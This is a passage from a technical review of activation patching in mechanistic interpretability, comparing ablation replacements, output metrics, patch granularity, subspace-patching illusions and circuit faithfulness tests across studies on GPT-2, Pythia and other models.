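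They consider this choice canonical because they define a component's importance as the gap between the full model's performance and the best performance the model could achieve without that component's information. Any replacement chosen independently of the prompt removes all of that information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must be due to spoofing.

Replacing A with a* does the least damage because a* minimizes g(a), the expected loss with A fixed at a. Zero and mean ablation each fix A at one value, so their expected loss can't be lower than g(a*). Resample ablation, with the other prompt drawn at random, has an expected loss equal to the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum either.

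Li and Janson tested the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which here replaces each activation with the one from a matching ABC prompt.

| Ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
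| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the increase in loss from zero ablation was avoidable. Optimal ablation's lower losses follow from the proof, so they don't show that it ranks components any better. The rank correlation is more informative because the definition of optimal ablation doesn't guarantee it.

The choice of replacement also affects whole circuits. When Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 88% lower than resample ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 32% lower than counterfactual ablation. The last result is the most interesting because the proof doesn't cover replacements that depend on the prompt.

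They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with an optimised constant instead of adding noise to it. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 on the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so noise had spread small effects over many layers. These figures are for attention at the last token, so they don't show how large the MLP peak on the subject should be.

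The constant used in optimal ablation can carry information about the task, though not about an individual prompt. If it is fitted to IOI prompts, it could preserve the signal that some name has repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over ABC prompts. A low score under optimal ablation may therefore only mean that a component does the same thing on every prompt in the set.

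### Do patched activations leave the model's normal range?

Token replacement avoids feeding the model an unnatural input, but the patch can still create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates in this way can leave the natural range for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Patching a few neurons between two ordinary prompts can therefore produce a combination of activations that no prompt would.

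Grant and colleagues also found activations outside the natural distribution when they tested three common methods. One was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace so that patching it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

Moving activations outside their natural range does no harm if the change doesn't affect later layers. The danger is that the patch activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sums three units and chooses class A if the sum is above zero. They patch class B activations by adding the average difference between the two classes.

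| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches turn B into A. The first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second uses unit 1, as a real class A input can. The output alone doesn't show this difference. The first patch still shows that patching can control the output, but its reliance on unit 3 undermines the claim that it reveals how the network normally recognises A.

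One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' responses. It flags patched activations that lie far from those in clean runs, and labels them harmful if the patch also has a large effect.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from normal activations is a poor guide to whether a patch worked for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which successful patches had relied on them. The distance measure used by *reward-lens* scored between 0.28 and 0.82 at identifying those patches, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the nearest natural activation never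 scored above 0.62. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it scored below 0.5 in every model, so the patches that worked for the wrong reason tended to lie closer to normal activations.

Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream of the patch. They forced later MLP neurons back into the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

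They then applied the downstream test to unmodified models, counting a patch as suspect if the logit difference that disappeared was larger than a typical natural one. No successful patch of a whole residual stream vector was suspect, and at most 0.8% of successful patches were suspect for any other standard method. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS finds. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement were suspect when they excluded only a few other directions. The risk seems to come from optimisation, since DAS also selected the planted pathways when they were available. Optimal ablation relies on optimisation too, and its constant need not be a value the model ever produces.

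The low rates are only partly reassuring about patching between closely matched prompts. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position. Liu and Chen did not try Gaussian noise or zero ablation, so their results offer no reassurance about those methods, which depart furthest from what a model normally computes.

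## How does the output metric change which components look important?

GPT-2 small outputs a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. To compare components, a researcher has to reduce a patch's effect on these logits to one number, and the choice among the usual metrics can determine whether a component appears to matter at all.

In the table, z_t is the logit of token t, r is the right answer and w is a chosen wrong answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where u ranges over every token in the vocabulary.

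| Metric | Formula | Insensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Single logit | z_r | Every other token, including rivals that rise just as much |
| Logit difference | z_r − z_w | Tokens other than r and w, and anything that moves both equally |
| Probability | p_r | Which tokens hold the remaining probability; most changes when p_r is near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | log p_r | Which tokens hold the remaining probability; further gains once p_r is near 1 |
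| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_t(clean) × log(p_t(clean) / p_t) | Which answer is right |
| Top-k accuracy | 1 if r is among the k highest logits, otherwise 0 | Any change that doesn't move r into or out of the top k |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and Nanda score a denoising patch by how much it reduces the KL divergence from the clean run's output distribution.

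Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt that asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the right answer jumped near layer 15 and changed little at other layers. Probability jumped near layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and log-probability levelled off after that. A researcher using only rank would therefore place the decisive step two layers earlier than one using only probability.

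### When both names become more likely

Suppose two names each have a logit of 2, and all other tokens are treated as a single option with a logit of 4. The probability of the correct name is e² / (e² + e² + e⁴) = 7.4 / 69.4 = 0.11. A patch then raises both names' logits by 2. All three options now have a logit of 4, so the correct name's probability rises to 0.33, while the logit difference between the names stays at 0.

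The probability triples because the patch makes the model more likely to output a name, but the patch does not help it choose the right one. The single logit rises from 2 to 4, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.43, so both metrics also show an effect.

Zhang and Nanda use a similar case to argue for logit difference. They imagine a head that boosts every name, and say it is important to the model but doesn't belong in the IOI circuit. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes the head's effect. This is an advantage only if the question is which name the model picks. In a study of how GPT-2 small detects that a name should come next, the subtraction would remove the effect being studied.

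### Why probability can miss harmful components

Now suppose there are only two candidate answers. The probability of the right one is then 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. The table shows how this probability changes when a patch raises or lowers d by 2.

| Logit difference before the patch | Probability before | Patch of −2 | Patch of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.006 | +0.041 |
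| 0 | 0.500 | −0.381 | +0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.041 | +0.006 |

The first row resembles a denoising experiment, which starts from a counterfactual run in which the right answer is unlikely. A helpful component and an equally strong harmful one change the logit difference by the same amount, but the helpful one has about seven times the effect on probability. The harmful one can't lower the probability by more than 0.007. In the last row, which resembles noising a confident clean run, a harmful component is again harder to detect, because removing it can raise the probability by at most 0.007.

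Zhang and Nanda saw this problem with the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10. When they replaced the second subject with the indirect object and denoised each head, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, while probability detected only 10.7. Probability and logit difference detected the same number of helpful heads in every class.

Probability can miss harmful heads because it cannot fall below zero. In the counterfactual run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if it scored below −0.027, two standard deviations under the mean, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. With noise added to the second subject instead, the average probability was 0.13, which left room for larger negative effects, and probability detected both harmful heads. With three unrelated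 names as the counterfactual, the average was 0.0005 and probability detected neither head, although logit difference still could.

The same comparison gives less consistent results on other prompts. All the results below come from denoising heads after token replacement. In the docstring task, a four-layer model with no MLP blocks completes an argument's name in the documentation of a Python function.

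| Task | Tokens replaced | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | First subject and indirect object | All three Name Movers, both Negative Name Movers | One Name Mover | All three Name Movers |
| Greater-than | Last two digits of the year | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; 10.7 as harmful |
| Docstring | The argument's name | Seven heads | Two heads | Three heads |

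Probability detected the fewest heads on every task, but a metric that detects more heads isn't necessarily better. On the greater-than task, earlier studies had also found all four of the helpful heads that KL divergence detected, but Zhang and Nanda report no such support for the fifth head that logit difference added. On the docstring task, the two heads that all three metrics detected are the ones that an earlier study concluded were directly responsible for moving the answer.

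KL divergence also missed both Negative Name Movers in the first row. A floor can't explain this, because KL divergence keeps growing as the right answer's probability approaches zero. The detection rule may be part of the reason. It compares each head's effect with the spread of effects across all heads, so a few very strong heads can raise the threshold for the rest.

The metric also affects where a model appears to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL, at every token of the subject, and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle ones. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the last token had a larger effect than the middle tokens only when measured by probability. Meng and colleagues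 used noise, so their claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token depends partly on their choice of probability as the metric.

Dividing by a probability can distort the result even more. For arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used a metric that includes the *relative* change in the right answer's probability. In a hypothetical case, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10 on that term, while a rise from 0.100 to 0.110 scores only 0.1. Zhang and Nanda found that this metric produced an extremely sharp peak in GPT-J under token replacement, and traced it to tiny probabilities in the denominator.

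### The limits of logit difference

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most because, apart from a normalisation step before the output, it is a linear function of the residual stream. Components add vectors to that stream, so a head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability could be large or negligible, depending on the starting logits.

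But a logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Suppose that "Paris" has a logit of 5 and "Rome" has 10 in the counterfactual run, and that the clean logit difference is 5. A patch that damages the model so badly that all logits become equal moves the difference from −5 to 0. This gives a normalised effect of 0.5, which suggests that the patch restored half the behaviour, even though "Paris" now has a probability of only about 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular concern in denoising, because the wrong answer usually has the higher logit in the counterfactual run and almost any damage will reduce its lead.

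They recommend checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, instead counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two options together keep at least 0.30 of the probability. This threshold would rule out the wrecked model above.

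The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher compares with the right one. In IOI, the other name is the obvious choice, but many tasks don't have an obvious choice. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", where the answer is 1, 2 or 3. They subtracted the mean logit of the two most likely wrong tokens from the logit of the right count. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, subtracted the logit of only the most likely wrong token.

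Subtracting the mean wrong logit from the right one can give a different sign than subtracting the highest wrong logit. If the right count has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have 6 and 1, the first metric gives 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the second gives 5 − 6 = −1. Only the second shows that the model would answer wrongly. Datta and colleagues kept prompt pairs whose clean score on the first metric was above zero, so their clean prompts could include questions that the model gets wrong. This suits their argument that models often represent the right count and then suppress it, but it would be a problem in a study of how models count correctly.

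Datta and colleagues measured restoration with logits because they wanted a score that is linear in the residual stream. They argue that probability is a poor measure of restoration because it collapses quickly once a token drops out of the top predictions. With logits, they found that denoising one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a normalised effect of about −0.10 to −0.15, which means it pushed the model away from the right count. To measure how strongly late layers suppress the right count, they instead subtracted its probability from that of the model's actual answer, since a gap in probability is easier to interpret at the output.

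### Comparing the whole output

KL divergence doesn't require a wrong answer, and it covers every token. It also treats any departure from the clean output as an error. A circuit that leaves out the harmful heads and so overshoots the full model's logit difference may look better than the model by that metric, but KL divergence penalises the overshoot. Heimersheim and Nanda note the drawback that KL divergence also tracks variation unrelated to the task. In the example with two names, it would pick up the head that boosts both.

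KL divergence can fail numerically. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that it became infinite for some models, including Pythia-160M, with both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Softmax in theory gives every token a probability above zero, but a computer rounds a small enough probability to exactly zero, and the KL formula then divides by zero. Wu and colleagues therefore reported logit and probability differences in their main results, though their experiments with KL divergence led to no qualitatively different conclusions.

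One alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the results. It stays finite even when some probabilities are zero. Dura and colleagues used it to test whether patching activations from a run with step-by-step reasoning moved the whole output distribution towards that run's. They still used their logit margin to test whether patching favoured the right answer.

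The opposite problem arises when two outputs are almost identical. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines PyTorch's functions for KL divergence. If two distributions differ by about one part in 10,000, their true divergence is around 10⁻⁸. The standard formula adds and subtracts much larger terms, and with 32-bit numbers the rounding errors in those terms can exceed the true divergence. The result may be too large, zero or negative.

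Patching an unimportant edge barely changes the output, so its score is especially vulnerable to errors in computing the divergence. Yang and colleagues report that these errors affected between 19% and 59% of edge scores in GPT-2 circuits, and that their repaired code almost eliminated them. Scores for strong edges should be more reliable, since the errors shrink as the divergence grows. The ranking of weak edges is less reliable, which matters when a researcher keeps a fixed number of edges and the cutoff falls among the weak ones. Setting negative values to zero, as is usually advised, only hides the problem, because many of the wrong values are positive.

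Different metrics sometimes agree on which components matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with an internal metric, the similarity between an intermediate vector and a reference vector, on an instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B. The same heads and neurons stood out under both metrics. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for every experiment, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one score.

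### Several right answers, or one long answer

Logit difference is less suitable when many tokens would be correct. In the greater-than task, if the war began in 1745, any two-digit ending from 46 to 99 is right. Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier ones. Unlike a difference between two logits, this score doesn't cancel a boost that all the candidates share, because there are 54 endings above 45 and only 45 below it. A component that raised the logit of every ending by 1 would raise the score by 9 without favouring later years.

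Probabilities are easier to add, because their sum is the chance of getting any answer in the set. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the rest, which always lies between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues also use logit difference when there is one right token and one wrong token, and probability difference when there are sets of right and wrong tokens. But probability difference has the floor and ceiling described above, so it can understate harmful components on tasks with sets of answers.

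Answers longer than one token need a different extension. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "40" and "45" begin with the same token, and a metric based on the first token can't distinguish them. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, met this problem when they studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They scored a complete answer a by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

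S(a) = Σ log P(a_t | chart, question, earlier tokens of a)

To compute this, they fed the model the earlier tokens of each answer instead of letting it generate its own, a technique called teacher forcing. Their metric is S(original answer) − S(counterfactual answer), normalised in the same way as a logit difference. For one-token answers, it equals the logit difference because log p_r − log p_w = z_r − z_w. For "40" and "45", the shared "4" cancels, so the metric depends only on the second digit.

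Niu and colleagues changed a bar's height by one tick on the axis and denoised the image tokens covering different parts of the bar. Restoring the region around the changed top gave an effect of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 0.33 and 0.49 for the unchanged body of the bar. A first-token metric could have missed this difference wherever the two heights shared a first digit. However, the full-answer score compares only two answers, and teacher forcing can score a second digit after a first digit that the patched model would not have produced.

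## How does the size of the patched unit change the result?

After choosing the prompts, replacement value and metric, a researcher must decide how much of the network to patch at once. A patch can cover anything from several layers to a single direction within one activation, and each option changes a different set of causal paths.

| Patched unit | Routes the patch changes |
|---|---|
| Several neighbouring layers | Everything those layers send to later components, and their responses to one another |
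| One layer's MLP block or attention heads | Everything the block or heads send to later components |
| One attention head | Everything that head sends to later components |
| One edge | What one later component receives from one earlier component |
| One edge at one token position | The same connection, but only at that token or between two particular tokens |
| One direction within an activation | The part of the activation along that direction, for every component that reads it |
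| One learned feature | That feature's share of the activation, for every component that reads it |

### Windows of neighbouring layers

Suppose two layers each add 1 to a total on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the output is max(0, total − 1). The table shows the effect of restoring clean activations in the counterfactual run.

| Layers restored | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
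| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Patching one layer at a time suggests that neither layer matters, while patching both together restores the whole output. Separate patches can also overstate the joint effect. If the output were min(1, total), patching either layer alone would restore 1, so the separate effects would add up to 2 although the joint effect would be only 1.

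Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL. To measure how much joint patching adds, Zhang and Nanda also patched each block separately at the last subject token and summed the effects of neighbouring blocks. For a window of five layers centred on layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other corruptions and metrics, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

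Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes. If only layer 15 is patched, layers 16 and 17 still read a partly corrupted residual stream and add corrupted outputs to it, whereas patching a window replaces those outputs with clean ones too. The layers may also perform a step together that none can perform alone, as in the example above. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Using probability as the metric can also create a gap between the effect of patching two layers together and the sum of their separate effects, even when their effects on the log-odds add. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.08 and patching either layer doubles its odds. Patching one layer raises the probability by 0.068, but patching both raises it by 0.178, about 1.3 times the sum of the separate effects.

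Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. A window's effect comes from patching all its layers together, so a peak plotted at layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 is responsible.

### From components to connections

Patching a component's whole output combines its effects through all later components, so it can hide opposing effects that patching individual edges reveals. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and its signal leads B to raise the logit difference by 3 and C to lower it by 2. Noising A's whole output lowers the logit difference by only 1, which makes A look unimportant. Noising only the edge from A to B lowers the logit difference by 3, and noising only the edge from A to C raises it by 2.

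An edge patch can still affect everything after the receiving component, because that component's output may change. Wang and colleagues used a narrower method for IOI, path patching, which blocked routes through other heads. Zhang and Nanda's whole-head patching missed some Name Movers, and they concluded that recovering the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

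The same distinction matters when researchers test a finished circuit. Suppose a model uses the edges A→B, A→C, B→output and C→output, but a search misses A→C. There are two ways to test the resulting circuit:

- *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges clean. C receives A's counterfactual activation, so the missing edge lowers the score.
- *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Because A→B is in the circuit, A→C stays clean too, and the omission costs nothing.

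*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) measured the difference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the right answer after "A B C D ... A B C" is D. The search method was ACDC, which noises edges one by one and removes those that change the output by less than a set threshold. Pythia-410m has 384 attention heads but 80,581 edges, so a component may have many outgoing edges that the search did not select.

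The researchers ran the search on five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were, then tested the edges that appeared in all five circuits (the core). Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was only about 12% when the test kept just those edges.

The 85-point gap applies only to this shared core. Whole circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 88% at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could have raised that average by at most 12 points. The shared core's gap shows that source-level evaluation can make a very incomplete set of edges look nearly complete.

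A source-level score is still useful for testing whether a set of components is enough, but it can't support a diagram of which connections matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level accuracy as the main measure. The IOI circuit's score also changed when Miller and colleagues tested it by edges.

### Separating token positions

Most automated searches make one decision about each edge and apply it at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways that summing an edge's scores across positions can mislead.

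| Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum | Largest size at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Edge P has by far the strongest effects, but they cancel when summed, so a search that uses the sum would discard it. Edge R ranks above Q because its small effects add up, although Q has the larger effect at a single position.

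Both problems occurred in GPT-2 small on IOI. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges with one method that allows cancellation between positions and another that prevents it. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, whereas lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%. A similar test for accumulated small effects gave a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

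Their remedy, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at each position. To avoid a separate run for every edge, it uses a linear approximation:

effect of edge u→v ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u and z*_u are the sending component's activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the receiving component's input. The gradient estimates how much the metric would change if that input changed slightly.

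This formula covers edges within one position, but attention also moves information between positions. A head at one token compares that token's *query* vector with an earlier token's *key* vector, which determines how strongly it attends to the earlier token. It then copies information from the earlier token's *value* vector. Haklay and colleagues replace each of these vectors separately, recompute the head's output and multiply the change by the gradient at that output. Their method can therefore distinguish edges that affect where a head attends from edges that affect what it copies.

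Prompts of different lengths are also a problem, because the fifth token may have a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues use a *schema* that divides prompts into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the "Subject" span, even though one is longer. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all matching token-level edges, averaged over prompts. Effects can therefore still cancel within a span, but no longer between spans.

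People can write these schemas, but Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. Claude did better when they marked the tokens that most influenced the model under study. On the greater-than task, the schema it wrote with these marks split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits built on that schema were less faithful.

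On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B. Faithfulness here was the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model chose the same token. Schemas that Claude wrote using the marks worked about as well as human-written ones.

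Part of the reduction in edges comes from the choice of unit, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every position. The method also requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, which limits its use on ordinary text.

Merging positions can also hide differences between circuits. If two kinds of prompt use the same edge at different tokens, a search like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues ran would show only that both use it.

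### Directions that work for the wrong reason

A head or MLP block can carry several kinds of information at once, as the S-Inhibition heads carry both a name and a position. Researchers therefore also patch single directions within an activation. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the projections onto v of the activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B gives:

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

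Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from prompt B.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a subspace patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3), which equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 both varies with the input and affects the output.

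The table shows patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch uses the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, and the output changes exactly as if the patch had replaced the real signal. Patching all of units 1 and 2 does not change the output. A patch can therefore have a large effect even when a bigger patch that contains it has none.

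Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the training method described earlier, to find two directions that carry the position of the repeated name in IOI. One was in the layer 8 MLP block, which contributes little to the task according to Wang and colleagues. The other was in the residual stream just after that layer.

They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect later computation. For the MLP block, this was the part that its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, the part that does not affect the three Name Movers' queries. In the table, a drop of 100% means the average logit difference falls to zero, and a larger drop means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

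| What the researchers patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself, while the residual stream direction's effect barely depended on the corresponding part. Makelov and colleagues could even find an effective MLP direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that the block learned anything about names.

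Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. This would help explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues found. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits by intervening along one direction. When they removed the unreadable part of that direction, almost none of the effect remained.

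They also consider another interpretation, in which the MLP block contains two directions that both carry the name's position but normally cancel. Patching one of them would then reveal a real feature that patching the whole block can't. They find this less likely, partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the Stanford group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and call these effects facts about how networks represent information. They mainly object that removing the unreadable part of a direction can also make a correct direction fail the test. In the toy network, removing that part reduces unit 3's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with what remains changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5,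 so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal.

This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1, which makes the patch give the full output of 5. The same test on the misleading direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. The reply is also right that, more generally, a real signal may vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores.

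Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a large percentage drop in a small logit difference can leave the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a drop of nearly half is still important for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues further object that the factual-recall experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may not generalise, and may only return the other prompt's answer.

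The two groups' IOI measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patching the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, while patching the MLP activation did so 4% of the time. They also concluded that the MLP block carries hardly any information about the name's position.

Their results also depend heavily on the size of the unit. A direction spanning the output of all the attention heads in layer 8 scored about 48%, but directions within single heads scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-Inhibition heads, scored below 20% together. Wu and colleagues infer that the information is spread across heads. But their score counts only changed answers, so a head that moved the logits only part of the way toward a different answer would also score zero, like either layer alone in the first example of this section.

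Researchers have more recently turned from whether these patches are illusions to which claims they can support. Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, count Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions as a departure from natural activations. They point out that a departure can mislead researchers about an intermediate step even when it doesn't affect the output. They also added a penalty to DAS training to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departure without lowering the method's accuracy, though they present it as a first step.

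A researcher therefore needs more than a successful patch to claim that the model normally uses a direction. Further evidence could include which components write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues provided some of this evidence for the residual stream direction. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it closely matches the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention. They recommend searching in the residual stream because earlier components can influence later computation at that position only through it.

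### Learned features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to divide an activation. They are separate networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of features, which a researcher can then patch one at a time. Unlike DAS, a standard sparse autoencoder is trained without regard to the model's answer, which should reduce the risk of selecting a dormant route. However, this doesn't keep the patched activations natural. Grant and colleagues found that activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder differed measurably from the originals, and note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

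Feature-level circuits could separate functions that share one head or MLP block. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test features and leave open whether repeated searches over features would still return different circuits. Feature-level circuits still depend on the contrast prompts, as the toxicity circuit in *CircuitSteer* did.

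## How far does a circuit's score depend on how it is tested?

A researcher who tests a finished circuit has to make the same choices again. The usual test measures faithfulness, and the best-known result is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI. That figure depends on the circuit and also on how they ablated the rest of the model and averaged over prompts.

### Seven studies, seven methods

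This is how Miller and colleagues classified the seven studies they compared. A path here is a chain of edges through the model.

| Study | Granularity | What the patch alters | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Whole output | Another prompt | All | Denoising | Circuit |
| Factual recall (ROME) | Layers | Whole output | Another prompt | Selected | Denoising | Circuit |
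| IOI | Heads | Paths to find, whole outputs to test | Average | Selected | Noising | Everything else |
| ACDC | Heads, MLP blocks | Edges | Another prompt | All | Noising | Everything else |
| Docstring | Heads | Whole output | Another prompt | Selected to find, all to test | Denoising | Circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | Another prompt | All | Noising | Everything else |
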